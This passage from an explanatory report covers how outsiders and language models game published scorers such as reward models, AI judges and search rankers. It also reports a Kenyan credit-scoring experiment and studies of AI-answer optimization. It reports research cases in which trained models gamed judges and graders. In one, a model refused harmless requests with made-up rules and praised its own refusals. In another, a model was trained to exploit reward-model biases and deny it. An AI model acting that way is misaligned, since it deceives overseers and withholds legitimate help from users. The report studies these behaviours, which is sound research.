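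Nothing similar slows the model's movement in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In the formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. The two methods' values of d aren't comparable, though, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further to get the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked much like stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance.

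The proxy's own score kept rising while the gold score fell, so a company that looks only at the reward model it downloaded won't see the decline. Choosing a larger reward model helps, because larger proxies reached higher gold scores and declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers had expected. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, although two sizes are limited evidence.

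If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score instead of falling, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign example. The researchers think it fell mostly because the answers were unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a gold scorer may not stand in well for people. If the proxy and the gold scorer share a mistake, answers that benefit from it will wrongly register as high quality.

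### More data and repeated rounds

Over-optimization also occurs without a reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on recorded preferences without building a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to such models, using the rate at which GPT-4 preferred their answers as the gold score, and found that the formula described them well. A developer who releases preference data instead of a reward model is therefore probably still giving outsiders something they can over-optimize.

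More preference data allows more optimization, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived, and then tested, a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the KL divergence is at most K:

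$$\text{best achievable gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

While K is small, moving the model further improves it. Once K passes roughly log M, the preference data contain no more information to exploit, and moving further mainly risks over-optimization. A tenfold increase in comparisons always raises log M by only 2.3. The tests went from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

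This curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold scores in the tests, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 answers per prompt that a fixed model had already written, so they haven't yet checked the rule in full training runs or with human preferences. If the rule holds there, adding data alone wouldn't make a public reward model safe for much harder training. Downloaders would benefit from knowing how many comparisons went into the reward model, since they could use that number to estimate when to stop training.

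Developers often repeat the whole procedure instead, collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers, training a new reward model, and training the language model against it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter language model.

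In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large divergences. Some over-optimization remained under every variant, and most variants gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the pooled preferences from all earlier rounds worked best. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was safest, because models that had over-optimized early were hard to correct. One variant, which always continued from the latest model, over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered.

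Wolf and colleagues explain that each new round of collecting preferences and retraining the reward model brings its training data closer to what the language model now writes, which may reduce over-optimization. Outsiders who download a reward model don't get this benefit. Its owner can publish an improved version after each round, but that version will have been trained on answers from the owner's language model, not the outsider's. Outsiders could collect their own preferences and run their own rounds, but they would then lose much of the saving that made the public reward model attractive.

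### AI judges that accept bad answers

Many developers now train against AI judges, either instead of reward models or alongside them. A judge consists of a language model and a prompt, so if the model is open, anyone who knows which model and prompt a developer uses can run the same scorer.

Some weaknesses of judges take no training to exploit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on five sets of reasoning problems, using nearly empty answers that contained no solution. The judges frequently marked these answers as correct. Both large general models and judges trained specifically for grading made this mistake, although the researchers also trained a judge that resisted the trick.

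Training finds subtler errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using only a judge's verdict on whether each answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. The table gives results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 problems it hadn't trained on.

| Judge | Answers actually correct, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
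|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33%, 30% | 60%, 88% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 33%, 21% | 59%, 94% |

The smallest judge ended up accepting practically everything, while the model trained against it lost most of its ability. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but size alone predicted this poorly across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely in how easy they were to exploit.

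Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this answer, as a person skimming it might.

Wang also trained both models on the true answers for comparison. This raised the accuracy of the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by about 5 percentage points, while training with the judges produced no detectable gain. The smaller model didn't detectably improve even with the true answers, so its flat result under the strongest judge isn't evidence against that judge. This doesn't explain the smaller model's drops in accuracy under the weaker judges as well.

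### Errors in the scorer and errors in the criteria

A judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular question. Training can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and describes the problem as optimization that builds up the bias. That bias can come from the judge's mistakes or from gaps in the rubric, which need different remedies.

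Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a cheap model that agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of criteria. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different developers, and took no part in training.

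To measure the judge's errors, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures probably understate the errors, because a criterion counted as an error only if all three panel members rejected it.

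The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by what had gone wrong:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
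- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had left unsaid.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the particular point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

A better judge reduces the damage from an incomplete rubric but doesn't prevent it. In both subjects, when answers were rated without the rubric, overall quality fell less than half as far after training with the strong judge as after training with the weak one. The panel of three judges also compared the medical model's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85,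 relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or undesirable material was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the researchers didn't retrain the model with different rubric weights.

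The result is relevant even when an owner discloses only a description of its criteria. An honest description can still be incomplete, and writers who follow it carefully may then make their text worse. Keeping the scorer's weights secret doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from the criteria as described.

A company that over-trains on a public scorer can sometimes detect the problem without paying for a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the language model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely it was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap tracked the panel's score in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In training against the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the judge's own score did not reveal the problem.

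All these tests measure quality with other AI models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one from another family, states that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of AI judges agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts tend to agree with one another. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

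### Whether exploits carry over to other scorers

When a company over-trains its chatbot on a public reward model, the harm to others depends on whether a different scorer also overrates the chatbot's answers. A leaderboard or filter can keep the bad answers out by using a scorer that the company doesn't have, but this gives little protection if that scorer shares the public model's weakness.

Several results suggest that exploits of one scorer often fail on others. By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, panel members accepted at most about 35% of the newly credited criteria, by weight, even when one member's agreement was enough. Wang gave wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters. Wang then divided the increase in the share of wrong answers the Llama judge accepted by the largest possible increase, so 0 means no more errors than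 before training and 1 means that the judge accepts everything. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18, so they hardly worked on the Llama judge.

Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The automatic marking misread some correct answers as wrong and counted them as fooling the largest judge, so the true range may be lower. Wang also cites an experiment by Zhou in which errors did carry over between judge families.

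The most worrying case comes from Meta and Yale. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning first.

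Every language model trained against the judges that scored immediately eventually earned nearly full marks from them, while its gold score collapsed. The exploits didn't work even on the model that had supplied the judges' training labels. With the reasoning judges, gold scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one 8-billion-parameter model had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite made-up rules forbidding them, and add a favorable assessment of its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The trick still worked on the gold judge after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

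The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that the researchers had not trained for. Arena-Hard ranks chatbots by having an AI judge, here GPT-4.1, compare their answers with those of a fixed opponent. The model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons, which put it above several of the leading chatbots, but only 39% on hard prompts. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. Despite these scores, both models would have been very poor choices for someone looking for a chatbot.

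This doesn't show that exploits usually carry over. The reasoning judges had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues left out that step, the exploits stopped working on the gold judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same developer, OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's judge lacks. Two other language models trained in the same way scored lower on Arena-Hard.

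Still, in both experiments, exploits found on a weak scorer tended to fail on other scorers, and those found on a stronger scorer were more likely to work. That makes sense if a weak judge has many peculiar errors, whereas fooling a strong one takes an answer that would look good to most judges. Releasing a strong reward model might then pose more risk to other people's scorers than releasing a weak one, even though the strong one is harder to exploit. Nobody has tested this properly. Wang used only one judge from outside the original family, and the two experiments differ in almost everything else.

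An optimizer also has to come across an exploit before learning it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines whether measurements taken before training can predict which of a judge's weaknesses a language model will find. In the main runs, the researchers seeded the model with faulty answer patterns. They also trained an unseeded model against a judge they expected to be exploitable. Only 5 of its 76,800 answers were of the relevant kinds, and the model never adopted any of them.

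A scorer can therefore have a serious flaw that ordinary training doesn't expose. An outsider who has read about the flaw, or found it by searching a downloaded copy, can deliberately supply the first examples that exploit it. Here, publication may matter more for people who set out to game a scorer than for companies that accidentally over-train on it.

### Language models that learn what their grader wants

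In the experiments so far, a language model learns about its scorer by trial and error. It could also learn by reading, since language models train on text from the web, which may include a scorer's published criteria or articles about its faults.

Models seem to gain some knowledge of the scorer before they game it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked models in a coding environment where a proxy evaluator graded their programs. Visible gaming appeared only once researchers could also measure a signal of what the evaluator would accept inside the model. But a stronger signal didn't reliably mean more gaming. In one comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the strongest signal but gamed the evaluator less than the other instruction-trained models.

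In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested more directly whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, a tendency they call reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

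The researchers trained models further on synthetic documents, written like academic papers, news articles and textbooks, that treated a claim about what the grader wants as true. Putting the claim in the prompt is a poor test, because the model may not believe it. The researchers made two copies of each model. They trained one on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while developers want ordinary loops, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

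If the first copy then uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. The gap is about zero if neither preference affects the model's code, and negative if the code follows the developers' preference. Comparing two copies is necessary because a single set of documents might make a model write more list comprehensions just by mentioning them often.

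The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed small when the documents involved no grader and instead set users against developers, or either of them against a fictional law. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

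A test of honesty gave a similar result. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Some copies of the model had read that graders reward completing the task at any cost, while others had read that graders reward honestly admitting failure. What the copies had read made little difference to the early version of o3 but a large difference to the late one.

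To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately trained to game their rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 points in the ordinary model to 86 in the version trained this way. A second altered model, which Redwood thought had learned the behaviour less thoroughly, changed much less. The 33-point gap in the ordinary model suggests that an openly available model may already favour its grader without this training.

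A second experiment used documents about a scorer's faults. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a model organism. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated Anthropic's model using Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it.

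The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, and country populations given in parentheses. Next, they had the model write several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the biases each answer catered to, and trained the model to prefer the answers that catered to more of them. They then trained it to deny all this when questioned.

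After training on the documents alone, the model could describe the biases when pressed and connect them with its own behavior. The second stage made it exploit the biases more often, including five that were left out of that stage, which the model had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers carried over less well to these five than training it on comparisons. The concealment came from the third stage. Before that, automated questioning regularly got the model to admit what it was doing.

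These results suggest that if a real scorer's criteria or known faults entered a model's training data, the model could learn them and act on them, including ones that its own training never rewarded. Text explaining what the scorer rewards would matter more here than the scorer's weights, because a language model can learn from the explanation but not from a file of several billion numbers in its training data. Publishing only a description gives outsiders the least to work with, but it may be the form of release that helps language models most. Audits of public reward models produce similar text, as do leaks and news reports about private ones.

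However, the experiments made this much easier than usual. Both used large collections of consistent documents written for the purpose. Pages about a real reward model would make up a tiny part of a model's training data, and some would be out of date or wrong. Knowledge about a grader also wasn't enough to make a model optimize for it. The early versions of o3 had been trained on the same kinds of documents as the late ones but paid much less attention to the grader, and the Llama model got a second stage of training that deliberately rewarded exploitation. Neither experiment checked whether the models earned higher scores from any reward model that people use. Højmark and colleagues invented their graders' preferences, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted biases with a classifier.

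Published criteria could also improve behavior if they reward the right things. The late version of o3 was more honest when it had read that graders reward honesty. But a model that is honest for this reason may stop being honest once it believes the criteria have changed or nobody is grading it.

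## Experiments in which people and documents compete for a score

A language model receives a score many thousands of times during training. People who want a loan or a high search ranking get much less feedback, usually a few results of their own and perhaps a look at who did better. A field experiment in Kenya compared what people did when they knew the rule used to score them with what they did when they had to guess it. The experiments on search rankings and AI recommendations don't make this comparison. In most of them, publishers never see the ranker, so the results show how far optimization can go without disclosure, but not how much further it would go with disclosure.

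### A hidden rule and a published one in Kenya

Many lenders in Kenya use applicants' phone habits to decide on small loans, and some applicants change those habits to look like better customers. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) imitated this situation with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use and offered them a paid "challenge" each week. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to the app's estimates of traits such as income or intelligence.

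In the last stage, around the start of 2020, a participant might be offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were a high earner. The researchers decided at random whether to show the rule behind the guess. Some participants saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw a plain-language formula that added a set amount for every ten calls made and subtracted a set amount for every ten texts sent. They could move sliders to see what different behavior would earn. The sliders let them try things out before committing to them, roughly as a downloaded reward model does for a writer. But no rule used more than three behaviors, so the formula was also easy to understand, unlike a reward model's weights.

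The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. On average, people who had to guess the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. People who saw the rule made more calls and sent fewer texts. None of these shifts is statistically clear on its own. Across all the rules, behavior moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the estimates when the rule was hidden and in 75.4% when it was shown. Clear movements in the wrong direction made up 21.1% of the estimates when the rule was hidden and 3.5% when it was shown.

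The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what each rule paid people with what it should have paid them given their actual income or other trait. The table gives the typical error per person (the root mean squared error) across all the traits.

| Rule | Ordinary weeks, no reward for changing | Reward offered, rule hidden | Reward offered, rule shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
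| Manipulation-aware | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Offering a reward while hiding the standard rule raised the rule's error by about 3%, which may be due to chance. Showing the rule raised the error by another 23%, so nearly all of the increase in this setting came from disclosure.

Each challenge lasted only a week, though, which left little time to work out a hidden rule by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a swindler who spent several months studying a lender's approvals using 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 from it in one day.

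### A rule that expects to be gamed

The second row of the table shows a rule that the researchers designed to account for gaming. To find out how hard each behavior was to change, they had paid randomly chosen participants in earlier weeks to change one behavior at a time, for instance with 12 shillings for every incoming call. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours.

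Suppose a person would naturally send x₀ texts and the rule pays β for each one. In the researchers' model, the person chooses the number x that maximizes

$$\beta x - \frac{c}{2\gamma}(x - x_0)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = x_0 + \frac{\gamma\beta}{c}$$

Here c is how hard the behavior is to change, and γ is the person's skill at changing it. The estimates of c were about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. With γ equal to 1, the standard income rule would lead a person to send about 11 fewer texts but make only one more call.

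People in this experiment also differed in their ability to game the score, as Frankel and Kartik describe in theory. People at the 90th percentile of skill found it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th, so the number of texts came to reflect skill as well as income.

The manipulation-aware rule is the one that best predicts income from how people are expected to behave after responding to it. Its penalty for each text sent was 0.107 cents instead of 0.395. It gave no weight to incoming texts, added a small penalty for evening texts, which are harder to change, and kept most of the weight on calls.

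Across all the traits, manipulation-aware rules were slightly less accurate than standard ones in ordinary weeks. But when participants saw the rules, the manipulation-aware ones had an 11% lower error, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the error was 5% lower, which could easily be chance. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that replacing a hidden standard rule with a published manipulation-aware one increases the error by 9.3%, compared with 23% for publishing the standard rule. Publishing a manipulation-aware rule that was already in secret use appears to increase the error by about 11%.

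These percentages differ between versions of the paper. The standard rule lost 23% and the manipulation-aware rule about 8% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), compared with 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). In all three versions, the manipulation-aware rule lost less than half as much as the standard one, which is probably a safer conclusion than any single figure.

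The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of disclosure. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers chose traits partly because the two kinds of rule differed on them, and such traits tend to be more sensitive to gaming. For income alone, showing the standard rule raised the error from $3.55 to $3.68, a small change given how few people received that challenge. Low stakes may explain this, since under the model a person with γ equal to 1 could add only about 5 cents to their weekly payment by gaming the income rule.

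The rules were also weak before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so a rule's error was only about 1.5% smaller than the error from paying everybody the same amount. A little gaming can make such a rule worse than no rule. A good reward model starts out more accurate, so it might still be useful after a similar amount of gaming.

The method would be difficult to copy for a reward model because someone would have to measure how easily writers can change each feature of a text. As a cheaper substitute for measurement, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on these predictions still did substantially better than the standard rule at estimating income,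 and about the same at estimating intelligence.

Other simulations tested two common alternatives. Dropping the behaviors that were easiest to change sometimes made predictions worse, because those behaviors still carried information. Retraining a standard rule each time people responded brought it close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, but further retraining made it worse. An owner who keeps updating a scorer therefore can't assume that each version will resist gaming better than the last.

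### Copying the winner

Publishers who compete for a search ranking usually don't know the ranking rule, but they can see which pages come first. Researchers study this situation with ranking competitions. *CSP* (2025), a paper on a simulator for these competitions, describes their usual form. Each player starts with a document and a query. In every round, players edit their documents, see the new ranking and can read their rivals' documents before they edit again.

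Players tend to copy whatever ranked highest before. Raifer and colleagues found this in competitions between people, and *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that it also happens when people compete against AI agents and when agents compete with each other. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) explains this copying theoretically, as a stable strategy for publishers who don't know what the ranker scores highest and want to limit how much they could regret their choice.

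Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, used this habit to steer what people wrote. The researchers ran competitions between students and, in some of them, placed a document they had written at the top of the ranking, whatever score the ranker gave it. For the query "barbados", such a document might discuss only the country's flag and leave out tourism. Other planted documents were very short, avoided the query's words, or contained those words but were useless to someone searching for them. In separate competitions, the researchers biased the ranking function itself towards one subtopic.

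The students changed their documents in the directions the researchers intended. In the competitions with a planted winner, copying the winner wouldn't necessarily have improved a student's rank, because the researchers had placed that document first regardless of its score. They kept these competitions to a few rounds because students would eventually have noticed that something was wrong.

Publishers can also exploit a hidden flaw in a ranker without anybody discovering it, by copying the pages that win. Goren and colleagues cite a well-known similarity measure that favors short documents. If short pages win for this reason, other publishers will shorten theirs without knowing how the measure works. Keeping the measure secret then does not protect the ranker from being gamed, and it also keeps publishers from learning that the brevity they are copying has nothing to do with quality.

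A publisher who only copies, however, can't score much higher than the best existing document. One who has the scorer can search for text unlike anything published so far. Lambert's half-finished sentence about walking the dog was text of this kind, and nobody would have found it by studying successful answers.

The competitions can't show how much secrecy slows publishers down, because Goren and colleagues changed which document ranked first and how the ranker worked, but not what the students knew about the ranker. Similarity between documents isn't a sign of secrecy either. Goren and colleagues note that, in theory, competing publishers move towards similar topics even when they fully know the ranking function.

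### Editing pages for AI answers

Much of the recent work concerns AI systems that read several pages and write an answer citing some of them. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means editing content so that these systems rank, cite or recommend it more often. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues, who formalized the idea in 2024, found that adding statistics, quotations and citations could substantially increase a page's visibility in AI answers. The same year, Kumar and Lakkaraju found that changing a product's description could alter what a language model recommended. Unlike most publishers, they had the weights of an open model and used them to compute the changes. Later researchers automated the editing. One of their systems, AutoGEO, extracts an engine's preferences as rules and rewrites pages to follow them.

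A measure of visibility counts such edits as successes whether they improve the document or only game the measure. Another system, FeatGEO, therefore optimizes for content quality as well as citations.

Most of these experiments edit one page and leave its competitors alone, which gives the edited page an advantage it may lose once competitors do the same. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto and colleagues tested the methods on product recommendations and question answering, varying how many publishers used them. Most methods were largely ineffective, and many lowered a page's ranking. Moving a page closer to the start of the model's input, as traditional search engine optimization tries to do, worked much better. Gains from the methods shrank as more publishers adopted them.

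If an answer cites only three pages out of ten, one publisher's gain has to be another's loss, no matter how many publishers edit their pages. Publishers may then conclude that the editing was pointless, and people who rely on the ranking to find good pages could be worse off if the pages that rise are those with the most persistent editors.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Gao and colleagues tested what happens to the ranking signal itself when many publishers keep adapting to it. Their simulation, published in August 2026, took its documents from C-SEO Bench, which covers six domains: retail, video games, books, general web pages, news and debate. They sampled 20 queries from each domain, with 5 to 10 documents per query, and repeated a cycle of four steps for 20 rounds:

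1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query. It does this five times, with the documents in a different order each time, and the researchers average the ranks.
2. A simple statistical model compares the top 10% of documents, the winners, with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, citations and similarity to the query. The five features that best separate the two groups, set to the winners' average values, make up the winning profile.
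3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites some of the losing documents, about 29% in each round, to bring them closer to the profile. Its instructions are to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
4. At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 grades each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and the average of the three grades is its quality score.

The simulated publishers therefore never see how the ranker works. Like real publishers, they infer what it ranks highly from the results, although the statistical model gives them a clearer understanding than most real publishers would have.

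The documents move towards the profile because the researchers told the rewriter to move them there. What the researchers wanted to know was whether closeness to the profile would remain a sign of quality. They measured this in round t as

$$\rho_t = \text{Spearman}\big(-\lVert \phi(d) - \phi^*_t \rVert,\; Q(d)\big)$$

where φ(d) stands for document d's values on the five selected features, φ*_t for the winning profile and Q(d) for the document's quality. Spearman's correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if the documents closest to the profile are also the best, in exactly the same order, and 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds.

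| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between the profile and quality fell in all six domains, by between 0.018 and 0.107 and by 0.068 on average. Quality itself changed much less consistently. It rose in retail, hardly moved in news and debate, and fell most in books, where the correlation fell least. In debate, a relying party who checked only average page quality would have noticed no decline, even though the profile's already weak correlation with quality had fallen by more than half.

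Averaged over the six domains, the correlation fell from 0.122 to 0.068 in the first five rounds, and only to 0.054 by the end. Since 29% of losing documents were rewritten in each round, about four in five documents that kept losing would have been rewritten at least once by round five. The profile seems to have lost much of its value once most of the losers had adopted it.

Readers may get less complete answers from the AI even when the average page doesn't get much worse. The ranker also wrote answers from the documents, and the researchers checked how many important points those answers covered. In the web domain, coverage fell by about 15 percentage points over the 20 rounds, although average page quality fell by less than 0.1 on the five-point scale.

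Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation with randomly chosen targets in three domains to check whether rewriting alone caused the weaker correlation. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the rewriter aimed at the winning profile. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them, with no sign that the problem grew over time, so accumulating falsehoods probably don't explain the weaker correlation either.

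The comparison with random targets is less reliable than it looks. In debate, the random-target runs began with a correlation of 0.009, so they had almost no correlation to lose, while the main runs began at 0.104. Another set of debate runs, which used a slightly different way of choosing documents to rewrite, began at 0.050. These starting values were all measured before any rewriting, yet they differ by more than the correlation fell in the main debate runs. Retail is a better comparison because its two sets of runs began at similar levels.

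The correlation in news also changed erratically. It had risen to 0.191 by round 15, above where it started, before it dropped to 0.060. The results for single domains are therefore weak evidence. The drop in all six is more persuasive, because if each domain were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all six falling would be 1 in 64.

The correlations were also low from the start, so the winning profile was never a good indicator of quality. They use closeness to five inferred features rather than the ranker's own order, and the ranker may have responded to qualities that the 25 features don't capture. The quality scores correlated moderately with human judgment (0.58 on a sample of 60 documents).

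The documents in CHASE hardly became more alike, although the paper's full title refers to "homogenization". Their average similarity changed by at most 0.014 on a scale where 1 means identical, and in retail it went down. The simulated publishers copied only a few features, such as length or the number of headings, and kept their own subject matter, whereas players in the ranking competitions copied a rival's actual text. A relying party that watches for near-identical pages might therefore miss this kind of optimization.

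### What a published ranker would add

If Gao and colleagues had given their publishers the ranker, the publishers could have tested each draft directly and kept the version that ranked best, instead of inferring five features from past winners. Like the models trained against weak judges, they might have found peculiar faults in the ranker that no winning document had exploited. They might also have wasted less effort on features that winners shared by coincidence. The first possibility would make the ranking less informative, but the second might not. The simulation did not test either one, because no group of publishers had access to the ranker.

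The Kenya experiment compares a hidden rule with a published one, but its participants had no public ranking to study. When they didn't know the rule, they mostly guessed wrong. Publishers in a search competition can compare winners with losers after each round, so they already know part of the rule before it is disclosed. Publishing a ranker whose results everyone can see may therefore have a smaller effect than publishing the rule did in Kenya.

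A filter that a developer uses to choose training data is closer to the Kenyan case. Its decisions usually stay inside the company, and a producer whose page is rejected may never find out. Without accepted pages to copy, the producer must rely mostly on general ideas about what such filters accept. If the filter were published, producers could test their pages on it directly, so disclosure might make a larger difference here than it would for a search engine.

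## What search engines' history shows about known ranking signals

Website owners have tried to rank higher in search engines since the 1990s, so search has a much longer record of outside optimization than reward models do. Outsiders have learned about ranking signals, the measurements a search engine combines to order its results, in four ways. Google's founders published the principle behind one signal, PageRank, in 1998. Google then showed the public a rough version of each page's PageRank, but later withdrew it. It has also published guidance on what it considers a good page. Finally, leaks have exposed internal material from Google and from Yandex, Russia's largest search engine.

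Because none of these disclosures was an experiment, their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes over the same years. Search traffic became more valuable and writing became cheaper to produce, and both gave website owners reasons to optimize whether or not they knew how the ranking worked.

### How PageRank scores a page

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described the prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Most search companies at the time kept their methods secret, and Brin and Page complained that this left search technology "largely a black art". Secrecy had not protected those companies from gaming. Numerous firms already specialized in manipulating search engines for profit, and website owners abused any text that search engines read but visitors could not see.

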